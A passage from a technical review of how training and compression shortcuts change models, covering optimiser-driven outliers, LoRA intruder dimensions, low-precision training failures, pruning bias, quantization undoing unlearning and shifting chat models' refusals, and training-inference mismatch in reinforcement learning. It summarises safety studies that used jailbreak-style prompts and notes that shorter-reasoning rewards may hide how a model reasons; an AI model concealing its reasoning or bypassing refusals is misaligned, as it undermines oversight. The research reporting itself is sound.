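SOAP reduced the outliers and improved the predictions in every case. In the standard model, storing weights and activations in 8 bits raised perplexity to 59.0 after training with AdamW but only to 16.4 after SOAP. This model had ordinary attention and separate normalisation scales, the two features that stopped OrthoAdam from working. A rotation learned from the gradients may work better than a random one, but the work described here doesn't compare them in the same model, and the two groups used different training settings.

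### Rival causes of outliers

Researchers suspected early on that normalisation layers cause outliers. He et al. confirmed Anthropic's finding that outliers persist when these layers have no adjustable scales. But when they removed the standard normalisation altogether, and compensated by weakening each layer's contribution and controlling the size of the attention scores, the outliers shrank. In models with 7 billion parameters, the average kurtosis exceeded 600 with normalisation and stayed below 10 without it, with about the same loss. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and optimisers that rescale weights separately.

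Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 also reduced the outliers in the smaller models without slowing training. Raising Adam's ε, which weakens the rescaling for weights with small gradients, had the same effect. At 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ brought the peak kurtosis below 10 even with normalisation, but training became much slower. The architecture stayed the same, so this is further evidence that separate rescaling contributes to the outliers.

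He and colleagues also found that layers with high kurtosis tend to give different tokens similar hidden states, much like the anisotropy of word vectors. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 at about the same time as the average correlation between tokens peaked above 0.8. An algebraic identity links the two quantities, but one can still rise without the other, and they do not claim a full proof.

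### Muon and models already trained with AdamW

A newer optimiser, Muon, updates each weight matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of pieces σ u vᵀ. Each piece maps an input direction v to an output direction u, with a strength set by its singular value σ. Muon gives all the pieces of an update about the same strength. Rotating the axes rotates u and v but leaves σ unchanged, so Muon's step does not favour particular coordinates of the hidden state.

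Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, cite work on such optimisers as evidence that outliers are a by-product of AdamW that a good model doesn't need. Switching optimisers late helps much less. Large outliers remained when they applied Muon to SigLIP2, an image model already trained with AdamW.

Chavan and colleagues also compared SigLIP2 with two less extensively trained relatives, CLIP and SigLIP, and found that the outliers grew with the amount of training. In the ninth layer, the three strongest pieces of the weight matrix accounted for 19% of the largest activation in CLIP, 14% in SigLIP and 99% in SigLIP2. In the first layer, they accounted for less than 10% in all three models. Chavan and colleagues attribute the growth to prolonged training with AdamW, but the models differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the optimiser's effect. To counter the outliers, they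 shrink the largest singular values during fine-tuning.

### How LoRA restricts an update

Fine-tuning can also create large singular values, and LoRA does so in a characteristic way. Ordinary full fine-tuning stores a gradient and Adam's two running averages for every weight. LoRA keeps the original matrix W fixed and uses

W′ = W + (α/r) B A,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. The number r is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B each have 65,536 weights, or 131,072 together. That is 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

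The saving in computation is smaller. Training normally needs three multiplications of similar size per matrix, one for the output, one for the gradient passed to earlier layers and one for the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the third for the frozen matrix, which leaves about two-thirds of the computation. This matches the figure of about 67% in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments of the same name described below. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, say instead that LoRA adds arithmetic, noticeably on a single GPU. The small matrices do add some, but at rank 16 it is about 2% of what LoRA saves by skipping the third multiplication.

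B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so the model is initially unchanged. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix, the first plain gradient steps are

full fine-tuning: −η G

LoRA: −η (α/r)² G AᵀA.

Multiplying the gradient by AᵀA removes its components along input directions orthogonal to all r rows of A. Those rows can change later in training, but the total weight update never has rank above r.

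### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA often adds strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, to a matrix, while full fine-tuning makes small changes to the existing ones. To find intruder dimensions, they compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix before and after fine-tuning. They then compare the output direction of each of the ten largest singular values in the new matrix with every output direction in the original. A direction is an intruder if its highest cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold.

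In a space with many dimensions, a direction can be nearly perpendicular to each of the original directions, even though together they span the whole space. In two dimensions, any direction has a cosine of at least 0.71, ignoring sign, with one of two perpendicular axes. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction at equal angles to all the axes has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each.

Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their ten strongest directions. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model fine-tuned on either code or mathematics, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the model fine-tuned on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model fine-tuned on six classification tasks, LoRA consistently produced them at ranks up to 16. Changing the random start did not change the pattern, and four variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

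Low rank is one of several causes of intruder dimensions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues kept α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, intruders appeared even at high ranks. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders. Far fewer appeared when they froze A with equal singular values and trained only B. They suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences between the matrices' strong and weak directions.

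### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. For RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured it by how much worse the model predicted a sample of its original training text. When they varied the learning rate on one task, the number of intruders rose with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97). In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders had no statistically significant relation to accuracy on the new task in either model.

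A high learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting, so they also changed the intruders directly. In each matrix of a finished model, they multiplied the strength of the top intruder by a factor λ and left everything else alone. Setting λ to 0 removes the intruder, while 1 leaves the model unchanged. The table gives the percentage changes in accuracy on the new task and in the forgetting that fine-tuning caused.

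| Task and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa, 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa, 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA2-7B, 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA2-7B, 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Code, LLaMA2-7B, 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

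Weakening the intruders reduced forgetting in every case, and strengthening them increased it. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse, which rules out the explanation that any reduction in the size of the weights would have helped.

Shuttleworth and colleagues' conclusion that the intruders' strength is not essential to the new task holds for modest reductions, but not in general. At rank 16, weakening the intruders to 30% of their original strength removed 15% of the accuracy on mathematics, which suggests that at low ranks they contain much of what the model has learned.

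### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, despite its intruder dimensions. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Biderman and colleagues on mathematics and code, in which LoRA preserved more of the model's earlier abilities but also learned the new task less well. The model may therefore have forgotten less because it learned less. In the RoBERTa experiments, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting on all six tasks, even though the two methods reached similar accuracy, within about four percentage points.

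Intruder dimensions cannot explain this difference, because full fine-tuning has almost none and still forgets more. Full fine-tuning must lose earlier abilities in another way, perhaps through many small changes to existing directions. The scaling test shows where much of LoRA's own forgetting occurs, but it doesn't explain why the two methods forget different amounts.

The advantage also depends on how people use LoRA. At high learning rates, it forgot more than full fine-tuning on the same task. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the LoRA addition into the weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the first task, but its performance on earlier tasks then fell faster than full fine-tuning's at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task had added its own intruders, an accumulation that can be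 avoided by keeping a separate, unmerged addition for each task.

### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

How well a model learns a new task is a separate question from how much it forgets. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on new tasks, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates for each setting. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, LoRA with a high enough rank reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Lower ranks kept up at first but then improved more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

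LoRA needed certain settings to match full fine-tuning. Many users apply it only to the attention matrices, as its inventors recommended. Thinking Machines Lab found that this did worse than applying it to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the difference, since attention-only LoRA with 250 million trainable weights (rank 256) did worse than feed-forward LoRA with 240 million (rank 128). Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some tests, and raising the rank did not help. This is probably because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training one matrix directly.

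The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. He, Ye and colleagues also found, in more than 3,000 experiments, that the learning rate affected LoRA and its variants more than any other setting, and that well-tuned ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. But Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruders and more forgetting at higher rates, while accuracy on the new task was similar. Someone who chooses the rate only by results on the new task could therefore damage earlier abilities without noticing.

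In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers, even a rank-1 addition matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gives about 320,000 right-or-wrong results, which contain at most one bit of information each. A rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million adjustable weights, nearly ten times the number of bits. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target for every token, so a large dataset can contain more information than a low-rank addition can hold.

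## What do pruning and low-precision numbers change?

Pruning and quantization restrict a model's weights themselves, whereas LoRA restricts how the weights can change. Pruning sets some weights, usually the smallest, to zero, and quantization stores weights with fewer bits.

The effect of pruning and low-precision numbers depends on when developers apply them. Low precision during training introduces errors into the updates, and later updates build on those errors, so it can change what the model learns. Rounding a finished model can only change how much of its learning it keeps. The effect of rounding is also easier to check, because the original model provides an exact reference without an extra training run. Pruning can happen at either stage, and developers often remove weights gradually during training, which lets the remaining weights adapt.

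### When rounding errors share a sign

Many developers train in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but far fewer digits. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.031 apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives errors of up to 0.016 in either direction. Over many calculations, these errors should largely cancel.

In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced a training failure that users had reported for more than two years. When GPT-2 language models were trained in BF16 with flash attention, the loss could suddenly shoot up after several thousand steps, and training failed. Training with ordinary attention, which computes the same function apart from rounding, did not fail.

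The researchers replayed the batches from a failing run in the same order, changing one part of the calculation at a time. Processing the whole sequence at once instead of in tiles did not prevent the failure. Two other changes each prevented it: using ordinary attention in the second of the 12 layers, and computing only the attention-weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors in 32 bits.

The bias in that sum comes from how programs compute the softmax. To avoid huge exponentials, they subtract the highest score from every score, so the highest-scoring token gets a weight of exp(0), which is exactly 1. They divide by the total of the weights only at the end.

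Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score, so each has weight 1, and their value vectors contain −2.34375 and −2.359375 in the same coordinate. Both are exact BF16 numbers, but their sum, −4.703125, is halfway between two neighbouring BF16 numbers, −4.6875 and −4.71875. If the small contributions from the remaining tokens are also negative, they push the total past the halfway point, to −4.70399 in Qiu and Yao's example. This rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. If the two large values had summed to exactly −4.6875, rounding would only have dropped the small contributions, an error of about +0.0009. If the two cases are equally common, the average error is −0.007 instead of zero. Weights below 1 usually avoid this bias because they produce products with more digits, whose sums can fall anywhere between neighbouring BF16 numbers.

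Flash attention reuses the rounded output when it computes the gradient. For the weights that produce a token's query vector, the resulting gradient error is

α Σ eₜ Mₜ,

where the sum runs over the tokens t, α is a fixed scale, eₜ is a number that depends on the rounding error, and Mₜ is a matrix that depends on the token's hidden state and attention. In the steps before the failure, the sum of the eₜ was consistently positive, and the matrices Mₜ were similar across tokens and steps. The errors therefore added up instead of cancelling, as in any biased gradient, and the weights grew until training collapsed.

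The fix works because subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the softmax unchanged. When several scores tie for the highest, the modified program subtracts a different constant than usual. If two scores tie at 3, the usual program subtracts 3 and gives both tokens a weight of 1. The modified program subtracts 6 and gives both a weight of e⁻³, about 0.05, and the final division restores the correct proportions. If the tied scores are negative, it subtracts nothing. With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps with either AdamW or Muon, and a larger one trained stably for 100,000 steps with AdamW. Because the fix alters only the rounding, its success is good evidence for the proposed cause.

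The evidence covers one failure in GPT-2 models. Qiu and Yao suggest that common stabilising techniques, such as normalising the vectors that produce the attention scores, work by making the matrices Mₜ less similar. They leave open whether the same problem occurs in larger models or in 8-bit training, which commonly uses 8-bit numbers for the feed-forward layers but keeps attention in BF16.

### Which images pruning affects

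Pruning can remove most of a network's weights with little loss of average accuracy, but average accuracy does not show which examples the network now classifies differently. Even without pruning, two networks trained from different random starts disagree on some images. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from this variation. For each test image, they compared the label that the unpruned networks chose most often with the label that the pruned networks chose most often, and called the image a pruning-identified exemplar if the two differed. They also used a statistical test to find classes whose accuracy changed by more or less than the average.

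The table gives their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. The networks in the last three rows were quantized after training rather than pruned.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, % | Classes affected | Images with a different most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
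| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |

Chance probably explains many of the smaller counts. The test for each class has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected even if nothing had changed. With 16-bit numbers, the count was 58. The 16-bit networks also differed from the unpruned ones on 2,019 images, more than networks with 30% of their weights removed did, although 16-bit storage hardly changes the weights. When the vote on an image is close, two groups of 30 networks can easily favour different labels. Comparing two groups of unpruned networks would show how often this happens. The counts at 90% pruning are well above what chance would produce, so most of that effect is probably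 real.

Even an unpruned network classified only 39.8% of the affected images correctly, compared with 81.2% of the others. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were affected. The affected images more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%), showed several objects (59% against 40%) or required a distinction between similar classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs (44% against 9%). Blurred or otherwise corrupted images were about equally common in both groups. Some images have more than one reasonable label, so a changed label is not always a mistake.

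### Why some groups lose more accuracy

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper limit on the harm to each group of examples. If pruning moves the weights by a distance d, the rise in a group's average loss is at most

‖g‖ d + ½ λ d²,

plus terms of order d³. Here ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient computed from that group's examples, and λ is the greatest curvature of the group's loss.

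Training brings the overall gradient close to zero, but individual groups can still have large gradients that cancel. Suppose one group supplies 90% of the examples and another supplies 10%. Their gradients cancel only if the smaller group's average gradient is nine times as large as the larger group's and points the opposite way. Changing the weights by pruning or rounding them can then raise the smaller group's loss much faster than it lowers the larger group's.

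The curvature of the loss is often greater for examples near the boundary between two classes. For a yes-or-no classifier that assigns an example probability p, the upper bound on the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Groups that the model already classifies poorly can therefore lose more accuracy.

Tran and colleagues tested this with a network that predicted ethnicity from the face photographs in UTKFace, averaging the results over ten runs. Before pruning, the "White" category, with 42% of the images, had high accuracy and a small gradient, and its accuracy rose at high pruning rates. The "Others" category, with 7% of the images, started with lower accuracy and a larger gradient, and its accuracy fell sharply.

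These results fit the theory but do not show that the gradients caused the difference. The formula limits how much a group's loss can rise, but the loss of a group with a large gradient may rise by less than the limit or even fall, depending on the direction in which pruning moves the weights. The cancellation argument guarantees a larger gradient for the smaller group only when there are two groups, and UTKFace has five.

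The proposed remedy adds penalties to the training loss when groups differ in their average gradient size or distance from the decision boundary. Tran and colleagues report that this removes much of the inequality. The remedy requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

Simple quantization replaces a weight w with

Δ × round(w/Δ),

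where Δ is the width of a bin, and all weights in the same bin get the same value. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the bins are wide, and outlier features can make them wider still when activations are quantized too.

A quantized model can keep its accuracy and still answer many questions differently. If 50 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 50 others go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but one answer in ten has flipped. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) cites 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues that found such flips in quantized language models. Kaya measured a similar effect in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

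Kaya gave the models harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and another language model judged whether the rest of each reply was harmful. The 8-bit versions predicted text about as well as the originals, but at least 65% of their replies differed from the originals'. Rerunning the unquantized version of two of the models, by comparison, reproduced all 100 replies checked, token for token. The judge's verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests, while the overall rate of harmful replies moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. Many replies were close to the line between refusing and complying, so one changed token near the start could switch them from one to the other.

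Flips in single answers therefore do not show that a shortcut has pushed the model's behaviour in one direction. A better test is to count the flips each way on the same questions. If the shortcut only adds noise, the two counts should be about equal.

### How rounding restores unlearned knowledge

Unlearning fine-tunes a finished model so that it stops reproducing certain training material, such as private or copyrighted text. The exact standard for comparison is a model retrained without that material, but retraining is usually impractical for large models.

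Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit quantization can reverse much of a model's unlearning. They tested gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted material, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats that material as an example of answers to avoid. They also combined each method with a safeguard for the model's other knowledge, either continuing to train on text it should retain or penalising changes in its predictions on that text. Models unlearned with a safeguard retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

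The table shows how closely the models reproduced the text of the Harry Potter novels, on an overlap scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
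| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model's score did not rise after quantization, so rounding brings back knowledge of the novels that the unlearned models still contained, rather than creating it. On a second dataset, of news articles, AWQ and GPTQ, two quantizers that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave almost the same recovery as simple rounding.

Quantization can easily reverse unlearning because unlearning changes the weights so little. Developers use low learning rates and safeguards to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights stay in the same bin when the model is quantized. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after it unlearned news articles. The weights had changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% had not changed at all. The 4-bit bins were 0.27 wide. If weights are spread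 evenly within their bins, a change of 0.00003 has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of moving a weight into another bin. At least 99.94% of the weights stayed in the same bin, so the quantized unlearned model was almost identical to the quantized original.

The bin width of 0.27 probably exaggerates the problem. It comes from dividing the full range of the weights into 16 equal parts, so a few extreme weights can make all the bins wide. Practical 4-bit formats often give each small group of weights its own bins, which can be much narrower. Mishra and Mehreen also mention widths of 0.05 to 0.1. But even with a width of 0.01, the average change would move only about one weight in 340 into another bin.

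The share of weights that stay in their bins does not fully explain the recovery. At 8 bits, about 99% of weights also stayed in their bins, yet the 8-bit models in the table had regained almost nothing. A likely reason is that a weight that crosses a boundary moves by a whole bin, far more than unlearning moved it, so a few large moves can approximate the effect of many small ones. The approximation is closer when bins are narrow, because more weights cross and each moves less, whereas too few weights cross wide bins to reproduce the unlearning update reliably.

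### Unlearning methods that resist recovery

The effect of gradient ascent without a safeguard survived 4-bit quantization, with zero overlap before and after, but the model had also lost all the knowledge it was supposed to retain.

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the unwanted material. Larger changes are more likely to move weights into other bins. On the Harry Potter novels, SURE kept the overlap after 4-bit quantization between 0 and 16.4 for all four methods in the table. But with gradient ascent and retained text, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

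SURE's results are weaker on questions about the novels' content than on reproducing their text. When SURE was combined with NPO and a prediction penalty, the model scored 37.8 on these questions at full precision and 36.9 at 4 bits. The quantized original model scored 36.8, and the retrained model scored 28.9 at full precision. Quantization restored little of the content because the model had forgotten little of it.

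Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, penalizes the unlearned model unless its output scores differ from the original model's by a minimum amount. They report that this makes unlearning withstand quantization, but their results on news articles do not support the claim. After 4-bit quantization, the overlap was 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it. One setting they recommend had an overlap of 26.1 even before quantization. A large difference in outputs does not guarantee that individual weights change much, because many small changes can add up to it.

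*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) introduced FOM-UL, which updates only the layers where the gradient on the unwanted material is large compared with the gradient on the material to retain. They compared it with SURE and with LUNAR, which redirects a model's internal activations, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a set of facts to forget. The table gives the remaining memorisation on a scale from 0 to 10. The original model scored 5.80 at full precision.

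| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 |

FOM-UL and SURE were about equally robust to quantization, but memorisation still rose by 97% with FOM-UL and 51% with SURE. At 4 bits, FOM-UL preserved more of the other knowledge, scoring 2.04 to SURE's 1.80, though it had scored 2.90 before quantization. LUNAR performed nearly as well as FOM-UL at full precision but lost much of its effect at 8 bits, so testing only the unquantized model would not have revealed the difference.

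### Is the change in safety behaviour specific to quantization?

Fine-tuning also teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and quantization could weaken this behavior too. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) stored weights and activations in 4 bits. With the best existing method they tested, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fell from 62.6 to 57.5, while its average score on general tasks fell from 68.0 to 65.3.

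Wee and colleagues argue that quantization methods try only to reproduce the original model's outputs, which does not specifically protect its safety training. Their alternative also pushes the quantized model away from the version before fine-tuning. This raised the safety score to 60.1 for Llama 3.1, but only from 66.5 to 66.8 for a Qwen2 model. They describe perplexity as staying low, but for Llama 3.1 it rose by 15% under the best existing method. The fall in safety may therefore be part of a general decline that any equally large disturbance of the model would cause.

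Kaya tested this possibility directly by comparing 4-bit quantization with other weight changes of the same size. The forced-start test, described above, used 562 harmful requests. A second test, the free-start test, used 400 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals and supplied no reply.

Quantization made Qwen2.5-3B give harmful replies more often and Llama-3.2-3B comply less often. With a forced start, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The judge's verdict changed to harmful for 68 requests and away from harmful for 33. With a free start, the share of prompts that Llama-3.2-3B complied with fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 changes towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. The third model, Qwen3-4B, had no significant change in either test.

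For the comparisons, Kaya subtracted the original weights, W, from the quantized ones to get the rounding error, E. Three of the altered models had the same errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three had random errors drawn from a bell curve, with the same overall size. Another model had the sign of each error reversed, so its weights were W − E instead of W + E.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
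|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 8-bit quantization | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed 4-bit error | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the rate of harmful or compliant replies. Kaya also scaled the real rounding error to half and twice its size and found that behaviour changed roughly in proportion. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

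The evidence supports this conclusion but does not show that rounding errors are special. A small change to the weights in almost any direction should have an effect roughly proportional to its size, and reversing the change should reverse the effect. The scaling and reversal tests would therefore probably give similar results for a random error that happened to shift behaviour.

The comparison with random errors is more informative, but it has only six draws per model. For Llama, the six effects ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The real error's effect, −10.3, is about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so it could be an unusually strong draw from the same distribution. The three shuffled errors averaged −4.8, nearly half the real effect. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random errors,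 which the study lists as a limitation.

Other 4-bit formats gave different results. AWQ raised harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points but did not significantly change Llama's behaviour. Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers, did not significantly change either model's behaviour. The bit count alone is therefore not enough to predict how a model's refusals will change.

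The size of the effects is also uncertain. Most replies reached the 128-token limit, and the judge often missed harmful replies that were cut off. The increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points by the judge's labels but 19.4 points by human labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya was the only human labeller, and the study covers only three small models, run so that they always produced the most probable next token.

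The quantized Llama model complied with fewer harmful requests, but it was no better at recognising harm, since it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style. Ordinary quality checks could miss such changes. With the rounding error halved, Llama predicted text almost exactly as well as it did before quantization, but complied with 5.8 percentage points fewer of the free-start prompts. Kaya therefore recommends testing each 4-bit version against its original, or using 8 bits where memory allows.

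## How do savings in reinforcement learning change a language model?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards for its own answers, and generating the answers takes most of the time. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system in which generation took about 80% of each training step. Practitioners save time by generating answers with faster software than they use for the updates, and some also reward the model for shorter reasoning. The faster software can bias the updates until training collapses. Rewarding shorter reasoning may make the written reasoning reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

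### Two engines with the same weights

An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates several answers to each question. A reward function scores them, often with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate training engine then recomputes the probability of every token in those answers, calculates the gradient and updates the weights. The inference engine loads the new weights, and the process repeats.

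GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer with other answers to the same question. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

The two engines use the same weights, so they should compute the same probabilities, but their calculations differ. The inference engine may use less precise numbers and different kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU. It generates one token at a time while the training engine processes whole answers, so the two add numbers in different orders. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router selects, and the token then passes through different weights.

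Researchers call the resulting difference in probabilities the training-inference mismatch. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that the average difference per token was small, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one answer by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", but the training engine gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a blank line.

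Small differences in log-probability can add up over a long answer. Suppose two engines differ by 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens. If the differences all have the same sign, they add up to 1, and the engines' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the signs are random, the typical total is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.032, which changes the probability by only about 3%.

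### How the mismatch biases the gradient

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of

R(y) × ∇ log π(y),

where y is an answer, R(y) its reward and π(y) its probability in the training engine. The average should be over answers drawn from π, but the inference engine draws them from its own distribution, μ.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, but the inference engine draws A 52% of the time. Both answers earn a reward of 1, so training should favour neither. Each draw of A raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 0.5, and each draw of B lowers it by the same amount. These updates would cancel if A and B were drawn equally often. Because A is drawn more often, the average update is proportional to 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, and training favours A.

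*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes this false update, called the drift, as pulling the model towards the inference engine's probabilities when the expected advantage is positive and pushing it away from them when the expected advantage is negative. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, makes the advantages for each question average zero, but the expected advantage at a given point within an answer can still differ from zero. It is usually positive after a correct first step and usually negative after a mistake, so the drift remains at the points where the model has most to learn.

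### Reweighting the answers

Importance sampling corrects the bias by multiplying each update by π(y)/μ(y). In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.52 and B a weight of 0.5/0.48, which returns the average update to zero. But for a long answer, the ratio is the product of the ratios for every token and can become extremely large or small, which makes the estimate very noisy, though still right on average.

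Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues applied to this problem in 2025, usually works token by token and limits each weight to

min(π/μ, C),

where C is often 2. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the inference engine gave it 0.02, the exact weight is 5 and the truncated weight is 2. A related method, masking, discards such tokens or the whole answer. Both methods accept some bias in return for less noise. Token-by-token weights have another bias as well, because they correct the probability of each token but not the probability of the text before it.

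Qiu and colleagues tested truncation with an inference engine that used 8-bit numbers (FP8), while the training engine used BF16. The 8-bit engine took about 10% to 20% less time per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 30% to 50% less for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Without reweighting, the smaller model became noticeably less accurate on competition mathematics than one trained entirely in BF16. With truncated weights, its accuracy closely followed that of the BF16 run.

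A fixed limit treats confident and uncertain predictions differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio for a token equals

p + (1 − p) exp(ε),

where p is the training engine's probability for it and ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds. If exp(ε) is 3, the ratio is 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A fixed limit therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens, even though Yu and colleagues found that ε varied little with confidence. They proposed the limit 1 + λ(1 − p), which truncates differences of the same size at every confidence level. On three mixtures of experts, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared across five mathematics benchmarks.

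They also found that there are many more extreme differences when the two engines select different experts. Rounding alone explained only the many small differences. Ma and colleagues proposed routing replay in 2025 to prevent these mismatches. The inference engine records the experts it selected for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. Suppose two experts score 0.3001 and 0.3000 and only one can be selected. A rounding error of 0.0002 in one engine could reverse their order, but with replay the training engine still uses the expert that the inference engine selected. Replay doesn't remove the other numerical differences.

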